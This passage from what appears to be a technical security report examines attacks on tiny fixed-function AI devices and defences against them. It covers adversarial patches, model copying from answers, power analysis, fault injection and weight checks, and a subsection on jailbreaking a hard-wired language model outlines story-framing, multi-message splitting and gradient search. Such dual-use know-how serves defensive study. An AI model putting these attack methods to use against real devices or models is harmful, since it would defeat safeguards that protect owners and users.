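An attack using a copy of the model, trained on the model's answers, flipped about one correct answer in seven. The same method was much more effective on the ten-category task, cutting accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that a detector with two answers is harder to fool because a picture has to change more to get the only other answer. Each yes or no also provides less information for training the copy. The gap between 73.4% and 2.2% suggests that keeping the weights secret is worth some effort, even though secrecy doesn't stop the attack.

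The 2024 survey by Huckelberry and colleagues judged quantized models about as robust as 32-bit ones, and Costa and Pinto found 8-bit models generally more robust. The 2026 paper argues that much of this apparent robustness came from testing with attacks that need a smooth gradient. Its own attack did about equally well on the quantized and unquantized versions of the person detector, which supports that explanation.

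A one-in-seven chance of success is too low for a burglar to rely on, but the burglar doesn't need an attack that works on an average picture. They could buy a module, try many attacks on it and keep one that works. The larger obstacle is that all of these attacks altered a particular digital picture, often in nearly every pixel. A passer-by doesn't know in advance what the frame will contain and can't control the wall and hedge behind them.

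### Printed patterns and played sounds

An attacker in front of a real camera can use an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that covers a small part of the scene. The changes inside the patch don't have to be small, so the attacker can choose any colours there, but the rest of the scene stays the same. To make the patch work in many scenes, the attacker adjusts its colours on a computer while varying its position, size, angle and lighting, and prints the version that works best on average.

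In the single-layer example, a patch over 5% of the picture covers 461 pixels. If the attacker can change the brightness of each one by half the range in the useful direction, the total changes by 461 × 0.01 × 0.5, or about 2.3, which is more than the invisible changes to the whole picture achieved.

The module's low resolution limits what fits on a patch. If a person 1.7 metres tall takes up 60 of the 96 rows, each pixel covers about 28 millimetres. A sheet of A4 paper on the person's chest is only about 7 pixels wide and 10 high, and by the same calculation it moves the total by about 0.4. The burglar could use a larger sheet or print on a whole coat. A simpler method, such as approaching behind an open umbrella, may also keep the module from detecting a person.

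Tests with real cameras have mostly involved larger detectors. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test in which a pedestrian faced an approaching car while holding an A4 sheet printed with a patch against their chest. The detector run on the car's video was YOLOv4-tiny, which is compact but still much bigger than the networks in the camera module. When the pedestrian held a blank sheet, the detector found them with a confidence above 0.9, so the paper alone did not hide them. With the patch, it missed them continuously for more than two seconds, from a distance of four metres until the car reached them.

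*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that detectors missed people wearing printed patches in a range of real scenes, with the strongest effect at 1 to 1.5 metres. A visitor at a front door stands about that far from the doorbell. The patches still worked with moderate changes in pose and viewing angle.

Quantization does little to stop patches. Rounding can erase a change of one or two brightness steps, but a patch makes changes too large for rounding to erase. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) tested patches on two image classifiers at several precisions. Even with only 2 bits per number, a patch attack called LAVAN succeeded more than half the time. These networks are much larger than the module's, but patches should survive rounding in small networks for the same reason.

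Attackers can use sound in a similar way against a device with a microphone, such as the sensor that listens for a worn motor bearing. Darvishi describes how a typical small device converts a window of about a second of sound into a compact table of the energy in each frequency band at each moment, then gives the table to a small network. To hide the worn bearing, a saboteur would have to play a sound that still misleads the network after passing through a loudspeaker, the factory air and this conversion. The saboteur also doesn't know when each window starts, so the sound has to work wherever in the window it begins. But sound can reach the device from behind a door, and one loudspeaker can affect every sensor in the room.

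### One model in every unit

Fixing the module's function helps against adversarial inputs in two ways. First, nobody can query the model over the internet. An online person-detection service has to accept picture files from anyone with an account, and a file can contain any bytes the sender likes. The fixed module receives only what its own camera produces. To feed it chosen bytes, somebody has to open it and connect something in place of the camera.

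The second is that a wrong answer has limited consequences. It puts the wrong voltage on one pin and doesn't give the attacker control of the chip, access to pictures or a way to reach other units. The 2024 survey's score of 4.2 for adversarial inputs partly reflects this, since it counts harm to the integrity of the result but none to secrecy or availability. If we rate a passer-by as someone on the same network instead of someone with physical access, the score rises to 5.3. Neither score accounts for what the pin controls. A wrong answer that leaves a corridor dark is a nuisance, but the same answer could let a garage door close on someone, so a maker should warn buyers against using the module that way.

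However, every unit contains the same model, which uses integer arithmetic and no randomness, so the same frame gives the same answer on every unit. A pattern that defeats one module therefore works at every house that has the product. Huckelberry and colleagues point out that a physical pattern, unlike a digital change calculated for a single picture, works repeatedly wherever the model is in use.

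A buyer can also look for the pattern in private. An online service can limit how often a customer sends pictures and close suspicious accounts. The module could slow its answers down, for example by changing its output at most once every ten seconds. Collecting 50,000 answers would then take almost six days instead of half an hour, but ten modules on a bench would cut that to 14 hours. The module cannot report odd behaviour, so its maker will probably learn of the attack only after someone has used it.

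The maker also cannot send a retrained model to fixed modules in use, although this matters less than being unable to send ordinary software fixes. Fixing a buffer overflow removes that flaw for good, whereas a retrained detector may resist the old pattern and still be vulnerable to a new one, which an attacker can look for in the same way.

The maker could also train several models and use a different one in each batch, so that a burglar would not know which model a particular device used. Transfer weakens this defence, since inputs developed on the 2026 copy misled the original even though the two models did not match exactly. The maker would also have to test every model separately.

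### Defences on a small chip

*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers on attacks and defences for models that run on users' own devices. About a third of the attack papers concerned adversarial inputs, but none of the defence papers did. Defences exist in the wider literature, but most need more computing power than a microcontroller has.

**Adversarial training** costs the chip nothing. During training, the developer repeatedly attacks the model and teaches it the correct answers for the altered pictures. In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that solve

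min over θ of the average of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The developer solves the outer part of the problem, and the inner part represents the attacker. The training doesn't change the finished model's size or speed. When Costa and Pinto trained their person detector this way, the average change needed to alter its answer grew about 13-fold, by one measure of distance. However, its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 91.0% to 78.5%, so it made more than twice as many mistakes. That accuracy is below the 80% target in the industry benchmark. The training also failed to stop attacks that transferred from the 32-bit version. This trade-off is poor for a light switch, though it might be worthwhile for an alarm that people have a reason to attack.

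**Filtering the picture** before inference is another option. Feature squeezing removes fine changes by reducing the number of colours and smoothing each pixel with its neighbours. Costa and Pinto report that it raised the 8-bit detector's score on AutoAttack pictures from 2.2% to 95.3%. This result is weaker than it looks because they reused pictures prepared against the unfiltered model, so they did not test an attacker who knows about the filter. The filtered model also scored 96.6% on ordinary pictures, better than the unfiltered one, which smoothing alone would not normally explain. The filter suits microcontrollers that have circuits for fast signal processing or fractional numbers. Pixel Defend, another filter they tried, uses a network with more than 2 million weights and doesn't fit.

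Smoothing does little against a patch. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that divides the picture into windows, finds those that differ statistically from their neighbours, and simplifies them. In the paper's test, a patch cut person detection from 100% to 14.28%, and the filter brought it back to 92.86%. The last two figures match 2 and 13 successes out of 14, so the test may have been very small. The three patch attacks used are older than the filter, so none was designed to get past it. The filter took 1.4 seconds a picture on a Jetson Orin Nano, a six-core board far more powerful than a microcontroller.

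**Certified bounds** guarantee that no attack within a stated limit can change the answer. For the single-layer detector, the guarantee follows from the same sum as the attack. The threshold of 0.6 corresponds to a total of about 0.41, and an attacker limited to changes of four brightness steps can move the total by at most 1.45. No such attack can therefore push a picture with a total above 1.86 (a score of about 0.87) below the threshold.

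For a network with several layers, the chip can calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. It calculates the middle and width of each range separately, which roughly doubles the arithmetic. The smallest detector in *Pex* would need about 6.8 million multiplications per picture instead of 3.4 million, which is feasible. But each range allows for the worst case in every number at once, so the ranges widen with each layer and often end up covering both answers. Developers can train a network to keep its ranges narrow, but this usually reduces accuracy further.

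Guarantees against patches require a different method, because a patch can change its pixels by any amount. One approach runs the network on one narrow strip of the picture at a time and takes a majority vote of the results. With 96 strips, each 8 pixels wide, a patch 16 pixels wide can touch at most 23 of them (16 + 8 − 1). If at least 72 strips agree, the patch cannot overturn the result. The chip would run the network 96 times per picture, which would take about 15 seconds on the slowest board in the 2026 experiments. A majority vote also works poorly for person detection, because a person at the edge of the scene appears in only a few strips. In Chattopadhyay and colleagues' comparison on a large image-classification task, two certified defences were right 35% and 31% of the time under a patch attack. The undefended network was right about 3% of the time under attack and 79% without one.

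**A second sensor** forces the attacker to fool two different kinds of sensor at once. The obvious choice for the module is a passive infrared sensor, the cheap part in many garden lights that reacts when something warm moves. A pattern on a coat does not hide body heat. Suppose the pattern fools the camera 90% of the time and the heat sensor misses 10% of people. If the module reports a person when either sensor reacts, and the two fail independently, the burglar goes undetected 9% of the time.

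The rule also lets a false alarm from either sensor trigger the module, so a passing cat could now set it off. Requiring both sensors to react would reduce false alarms, but the burglar would then have to fool only one of them. The new sensor adds an input to the attack surface, although a sensor that outputs only a high or low voltage gives an attacker almost nothing to exploit.

**Time filters** combine the answers from several frames and use only a few instructions and bytes of memory. One example is Darvishi's rule that several frames must agree. Darvishi advises developers to test such filters together with the model. A filter can make an attack harder or easier, depending on which mistake it is meant to prevent.

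Suppose a pattern hides a burglar in 90% of frames, and the burglar is in view for two seconds, which is twelve frames on the slowest board. If one detection sets off the alarm, the burglar escapes with probability 0.9¹², or about 28%. Requiring three detections, the usual filter against false alarms from posters and shadows, raises that probability to about 89%.

Even 28% is too optimistic, because it assumes that the frames are independent. In the test with the approaching car, the detector missed the pedestrian for more than two seconds straight because the same pattern stayed in view. A filter helps most when movement changes the pattern's size and angle enough that the pattern sometimes fails. The maker could use one threshold to start a detection and a lower one to end it, so that after a single good detection the burglar would have to push the score down much further to disappear again.

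For the fixed module, a heat sensor and an alarm that triggers on a single detection would probably give the most protection for the money, if the owner can accept more false alarms. The maker could add adversarial training later in a new batch, after measuring how much it reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### Jailbreaks of a hard-wired language model

A language model with its weights in the wiring, like the one in Taalas's HC1, has the same kind of weakness. Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. It might hide the request in a story, spread it over several messages or add strange-looking text found by a search program. The chip processes the prompt correctly, just as the camera module correctly processes an adversarial frame.

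Hard-wiring the weights makes the model's response to every prompt permanent, including prompts nobody has tried yet. Refusals come from the same weights as all the other answers, not from a separate mechanism that the chip could enforce, so hard-wiring the weights also preserves any gaps that training left. A jailbreak that works on the chip today will keep working on it unless something around the model changes.

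Because the model in HC1 is public, attackers can search for jailbreaks on their own computers, using its weights and gradients. HC1 runs a compressed version, so a jailbreak found on the public model still has to transfer to it. Costa and Pinto's results are for detectors, which are very different models, but they suggest that rounding the weights is not a reliable defense.

The operator of a server with such a chip has remedies that the camera module's owner lacks. The operator can run separate software that checks the prompts going into the chip and the answers coming out, and can update that software. An adapter trained on known jailbreaks could also strengthen the model's refusals. But a wrong answer can do more harm. The camera module's mistake changes one voltage, whereas a language model's answer may go to a program that sends emails or deletes files. The operator can limit the harm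 by restricting what that program may do, whatever text it receives.

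## Attacks by someone who holds the device

A burglar can fool the camera module from across the garden, but preparing the attack is easier with a unit on a workbench. Small, cheap devices are hard to protect against this. The module hangs unwatched on an outside wall, and anyone can buy an identical one and work on it for weeks. A failed attempt costs only the price of another unit. A payment terminal can erase its secret keys when somebody opens the case, but that requires sensors and backup power, which are hard to justify in a doorbell.

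A burglar gains little by tampering with the unit on the victim's wall, since anyone who can open it can also cut its output wire. An identical unit on the attacker's own bench is more useful, because what the attacker learns from it also applies to the one on the wall.

### Reading out the firmware and weights

Developers use a chip's debug port to inspect its memory, and a thief can do the same. Many chips offer readback protection, a setting that stops a connected computer from reading the flash. Tan and colleagues looked for it in 1,458 firmware images for Nordic's chips and found it switched on in 32, or about 2%. The true share may be higher, because a maker can also switch it on at the factory with a programming tool, which might leave no trace in the image.

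A lock can also fail. On Nordic's older nRF51 chips, the lock stopped a debugger from reading the flash directly, but the debugger could still make the processor read it. Nordic improved the lock in its next series, but researchers bypassed it by briefly disturbing the chip's supply voltage. Tan and colleagues list weaknesses in similar locks from STMicroelectronics, NXP and Texas Instruments. These attacks take skill and equipment, so a lock still stops a casual thief.

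Fixing the contents of a chip does not make them secret. A lock that prevents writing to flash may still allow reading, so the maker has to set a read lock as well. Nobody can rewrite mask ROM or wired-in weights, but a specialist may be able to open the chip and work out the contents from its layers.

The fixed design helps mainly by leaving less to steal. The connected module stores the home's Wi-Fi password and the owner's cloud account credentials, so a thief who takes it off the wall may be able to get into the network and the account. The fixed module holds only a program and a model, which are the same in every unit.

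Encryption is useful when the weights are in a separate memory chip, as in Stewart and colleagues' person detector, because a thief could otherwise read that chip directly. But it may not protect the weights from changes. *Tessera* (2026), a design for decrypting weights on their way into an AI accelerator, combines each bit of the weights with a bit from a secret sequence, so flipping a bit in the encrypted copy flips the same bit in the decrypted weight. Someone who can write to the memory could turn a weight of 5 (00000101) into −123 (10000101) without knowing the key. The proposed remedy is to store check values as well and stop if the weights do not match them.

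### Working out weights from power use

An attacker who can't read the memory can measure the chip while it calculates. A chip's power use depends slightly on the numbers it handles, and a common approximation is that it rises with the number of ones in their binary form. The attacker feeds in known inputs, predicts the power use for every possible value of a weight, and keeps the value whose predictions fit best. Suppose the weight is 4, 5 or 6:

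| Input | Product if the weight is 4 | If it is 5 | If it is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 = 1100, two ones | 15 = 1111, four ones | 18 = 10010, two ones |
| 5 | 20 = 10100, two ones | 25 = 11001, three ones | 30 = 11110, four ones |

If the chip uses more power for an input of 3 than for an input of 5, only a weight of 5 is consistent with that difference. Real measurements are noisy, so the attacker needs many of them.

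This works well for a single weight on the kind of chip the module uses. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) measured an Arm Cortex-M4 microcontroller running a network with 67 weights. They recovered all 32 bits of the first weight in 99% of attempts with 171 recordings of the chip's power use, and in every attempt with 263 or more. Conditions favoured the attacker, who could choose the inputs and had first made 50,000 recordings on the same physical board, programmed with known weights.

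Recovering a whole network is much harder. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, simulated an attacker who measures without any noise. Fewer than ten recordings were enough to recover the key of AES, a standard encryption method, but the recovered copy of an eight-layer network still contained errors after 150,000. One reason is that networks discard information, so deeper layers receive less varied inputs and different candidate weights become harder to tell apart. The other is that when a chip adds a small product to a large running total in a format with fractional values, rounding often removes the effect of a slight change in the weight.

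An attacker may not need the exact weights, however. With 5,000 noise-free recordings, Qaiss and colleagues made a copy of the eight-layer network that was as accurate as the original and just as useful for preparing adversarial pictures. The slowest board in the 2026 experiments with person detectors would take about 13 minutes to process 5,000 pictures. An 11-layer network took 20,000 recordings, and 200,000 were not enough for one with 21 layers, even though computing time for that attempt would have cost over $5,000. An attacker who had only the first layers still needed fewer labelled pictures to train the rest.

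The attack failed at a realistic noise level, estimated from earlier measurements of a graphics processor. From more than 12 million recordings, it recovered 33.9% of the weights in the first layer of a trained network and 1.74% in the second. This is only limited reassurance for the module's maker, since a microcontroller does fewer things at once than a graphics processor and is probably easier to measure. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work that retrieved networks from several microcontrollers, though Qaiss and colleagues consider such demonstrations limited to very small networks or the first layers of larger ones.

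They also didn't test integer networks, which they suggest may be easier to attack. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, and integer addition doesn't round, so the module's network may lack one of the two obstacles.

Fixing the module's function does little to prevent power analysis. Leaving out the operating system may even help the attacker, because a chip that repeats one loop without interruption produces recordings of power use that are easy to align. Weights built into the wiring still affect power use. Doing many multiplications at once, as HC1 does, makes measurement harder because the attacker sees their combined effect. But HC1's main weights are public, and a customer's secret may be only the adapter. *Kraken* (2026) notes that someone stealing a model adapted in this way needs only the small set of changed weights.

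The standard defence is masking. Each time the chip uses a weight *w*, it picks a random number *r*, multiplies the input by *r* and by *w − r* separately, and adds the results. Neither *r* nor *w − r* reveals *w* on its own. Masking doubles the multiplications, needs a steady supply of random numbers and complicates the steps between layers. Tsiatsikas and colleagues, summarising the 2024 survey of attacks on small devices, list it among the defences that need too much computation for microcontrollers. Signed boot and readback protection remain practical.

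### Disturbing a calculation or a stored number

Fault injection changes what the chip does. A short electromagnetic pulse near the chip, or a brief change in its supply voltage, can flip bits in memory or make the processor skip an instruction. An attacker with the module on a bench would probably find this most useful for defeating the readback lock. An attacker who can keep the device running in place might also want to make it give a wrong answer, for example to a distant computer that would detect a cut wire.

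Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, tested how the number format of the weights affects the damage. They used four image classifiers that sort pictures into 1,000 categories (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and VGG-11), each in four formats: 32-bit and 16-bit numbers with fractional values, and 8-bit and 4-bit integers. They loaded the weights into a 4 MB memory chip one section at a time and fired a single pulse at it from a commercial generator mounted on a modified 3D printer. Then they put the damaged section back into the model and measured its accuracy on 4,096 pictures.

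| Network | Format | Accuracy before | First section hit | Middle section hit | Last section hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8-bit integer | 68.8% | 0.07% | 0.68% | 6.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 8-bit integer | 72.6% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 8-bit integer | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.2% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 4-bit integer | 74.7% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 22.2% |
| VGG-11 | 32-bit | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
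| VGG-11 | 16-bit | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.8% |
| VGG-11 | 8-bit integer | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.1% | 54.1% |
| VGG-11 | 4-bit integer | 68.2% | 0.07% | 65.0% | 20.2% |

Random guessing would score 0.1%. The three ResNets fell to about that level in both fractional formats, wherever the pulse hit.

The pulse flipped a similar share of bits in every format, about 6% to 7.5%, so the difference comes from what a flipped bit does. A 32-bit floating-point number stores its size as a power of two, so one flip can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A weight that large swamps everything added to it. An 8-bit integer always stays between −128 and 127.

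Breier and colleagues conclude that the 8-bit format offers the best balance, noting that VGG-11 kept around 70% accuracy in it. That result applies only to the middle of the network. One VGG-11 layer takes up about 98 MB at 8 bits, and a pulse changed roughly 0.6% of its weights. The camera module's whole network is only about 250 KB and would fit into the damaged area many times over. The module's results would probably be closer to those for the first sections in the table, where every network became useless.

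The experiment did not test a complete device. The pictures went through a separate graphics processor, and the pulse hit working memory in its own chip, whereas a microcontroller usually keeps its weights in flash. Breier and colleagues cite earlier work on a microcontroller with an Arm Cortex-M4 processor running an 8-bit network, where making the processor skip one instruction could change the network's answer.

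### Flash, ROM and wiring compared

Where the maker puts the weights determines which of these attacks can reach them:

| Weights stored in | Rewriting | Faults | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritable memory | Possible unless a lock prevents it | May change the stored weight until the device reloads it | Possible through a port if the lock is off or fails |
| On-chip ROM | Impossible | Can change a weight on its way to the processor, but not the stored copy | As for rewritable memory, or by opening the chip |
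| Wiring | Impossible | Can change the result of a multiplication, but not the weight | By opening the chip and reconstructing the circuits |

ROM gives weaker protection on some chips. Because a factory can't correct ROM after making it, certain NXP microcontrollers include a circuit that substitutes new values for parts of the ROM. Tan and colleagues report that a flaw let even code with limited privileges misuse this circuit to gain more privileges. A maker who relies on ROM should check that the chip has no such circuit or that the firmware can permanently disable it.

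Wiring in the weights does not protect the intermediate results, which the chip has to keep in writable memory or registers. A layer adds up its products in a 32-bit total. With 8-bit inputs and weights, no product is larger than about 32,000, but flipping either of the two highest bits of the total changes it by more than a billion. The chip then scales the total back to 8 bits, which reduces the error to a single value at the end of the 8-bit range.

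A fault in an early layer would produce one wrong value among thousands and would often make no difference. The last layer has only two totals, one for "person" and one for "no person", so a fault there can reverse the answer. The comparison with the threshold and the instruction that sets the output pin are just as exposed. The damage usually lasts for one frame, since the next picture overwrites the buffers. An attacker who wants to hide a person for a minute would have to repeat the fault hundreds of times.

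The firmware can make this harder by repeating the last few steps and checking that the results match. The comparison with the threshold takes only a few instructions, so doing it three times adds almost no time. Running the whole network twice would double the time per frame.

### Checking the weights with a hidden code

A maker who keeps the weights in rewritable memory can have the device check them before use. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, describe a scheme that hides the check in the weights themselves. One version is a small circuit that examines weights as they pass from memory to an accelerator:

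1. Before the device ships, the maker's software takes the weights in blocks of 16. The top seven bits of each weight give 112 bits.
2. It calculates 14 check bits from those 112 and scrambles them with a secret key.
3. It writes the scrambled bits into the lowest bit of 14 of the weights, which changes each weight by at most one step.
4. On the device, the circuit unscrambles the check bits whenever it loads a block and tests whether they still match.

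The check catches any change of up to four bits in a block. It needs no extra memory. Storing the check bits separately would make the weights 10.9% larger, or about 27 KB for the module's 250 KB network, so the saving matters less than it would for a large model. In the design software, the circuit added 0.41% to the accelerator's area and 0.63% to the power it uses while switching, and it did not slow the calculation. Nobody has yet reported making the circuit as a chip.

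The circuit only raises an alarm. A related software version is needed to correct the weights. It uses more check bits and stores them in the less sensitive layers. When an attacker flipped 500 carefully chosen bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18, accuracy on a ten-category task fell to 10.1%, the level of guessing, and the correction restored it to 94.9%. Networks designed for small devices did worse. With the same code, MobileNet-V2 reached only 17%, and a stronger code left the compact networks at 64% and 10%. The camera module would use a compact network, so detecting damage would help it more than trying to repair it.

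The secret key also doesn't protect against every change to the memory. The check is linear, so certain sets of five or more flipped bits cancel out and pass it whatever the key is. An imprecise pulse would rarely produce such a set, but an attacker who could write chosen values to the memory could. To detect this, the maker needs a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole model, calculated with a key. In software this would probably take about a tenth of a second for 250 KB, so the module could do it at power-on and every few minutes, but not for each frame.

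The designer has to decide what the device does when a check fails. An alarm sensor should report a person, because a burglar would want it to stay silent, and a garage door should stop. These checks don't cover the intermediate results, and a well-timed fault could also make the processor skip the check.

### Proving which model gave an answer

Sometimes the person relying on an answer is far from the device and wants evidence that the right model produced it. For example, a city might pay a contractor according to how many people its sensors count. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) presents a way for a small device to supply this evidence using TrustZone-M, a feature of some Arm microcontrollers that divides the chip into a secure part and a normal part.

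The obvious approach is to run the network in the secure part, but that part has little memory, and a flaw in the network code could expose the keys stored there. Kiri and colleagues run the network in normal memory instead, under temporary protection that the secure part enforces. A single answer works like this:

1. The person checking the answer sends a number that nobody has used before.
2. The secure part locks the memory that holds the network code and weights, so that no other software can read or alter them.
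3. The code reads the camera and runs the network. If anything interferes, the secure part stops the run.
4. The secure part uses a secret key to calculate a proof from the new number, the code and model, and the answer.
5. The checker verifies the proof. An answer from a different model, or an old answer sent again, would not match.

The checker never receives the picture, so the people in it keep their privacy. On the test board, the protection added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to the time for each answer. It also needed 95.6% less trusted code than designs that put the network in the secure part.

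Someone who holds the device could still replace the camera with another circuit, and the module would then issue a valid proof for a picture that the camera never took. Kiri and colleagues also exclude side channels and fault injection, either of which might expose the secret key. Each unit should have its own key, so that an attacker who extracts one can forge answers from that unit only.

The fixed module could not use this scheme as it stands because it has no input for the number in step 1, and adding an input would create a new entry point. The module could instead number its own answers and send a proof with each, but it would need writable memory to keep the last number through power cuts.

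The design also lets the model's owner limit how many answers a device gives, to make it harder to copy the model from its answers. This limit suits a device that gives a few answers a day, but a camera that takes 0.16 seconds a frame produces 540,000 a day in normal use, and the 2026 copying experiment needed 50,000.

### One unit can expose all the others

A physical attack changes only the unit the attacker is holding, but a model stolen from that unit can help the attacker target the others, because they all contain the same model. Huckelberry and colleagues give the example of a sticker on a number plate that hides the car from parking detectors. An attacker needs to study only one detector to design the sticker, which could then work on all of them.

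Such a pattern works better when the attacker has a better copy of the model. Attacks on person detectors did far more damage when researchers prepared them with the original weights than with a copy trained on yes-or-no answers. An attacker who reads out the flash can multiply each 8-bit weight by its scale to recover the original value to within half a quantization step, then calculate gradients from the recovered weights. Costa and Pinto used the true 32-bit weights, so their attack may have worked slightly better than this one would. In simulations by Qaiss and colleagues, approximate copies were as useful as exact ones, which suggests that the difference would be small.

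Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that half of the defence papers they reviewed were about protecting the model from theft, compared with about a quarter of the attack papers. For a product sold in shops, such protection can only delay theft. If a maker has sold 100,000 modules, an attacker needs to extract the weights from only one. Giving each module its own key does not change this, because every key decrypts the same weights.

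Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design is that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. For the module, this means locking the flash but testing the detector as though the lock had already failed. The maker can run this test before any units ship, because it has the weights and can prepare the strongest attacks itself.
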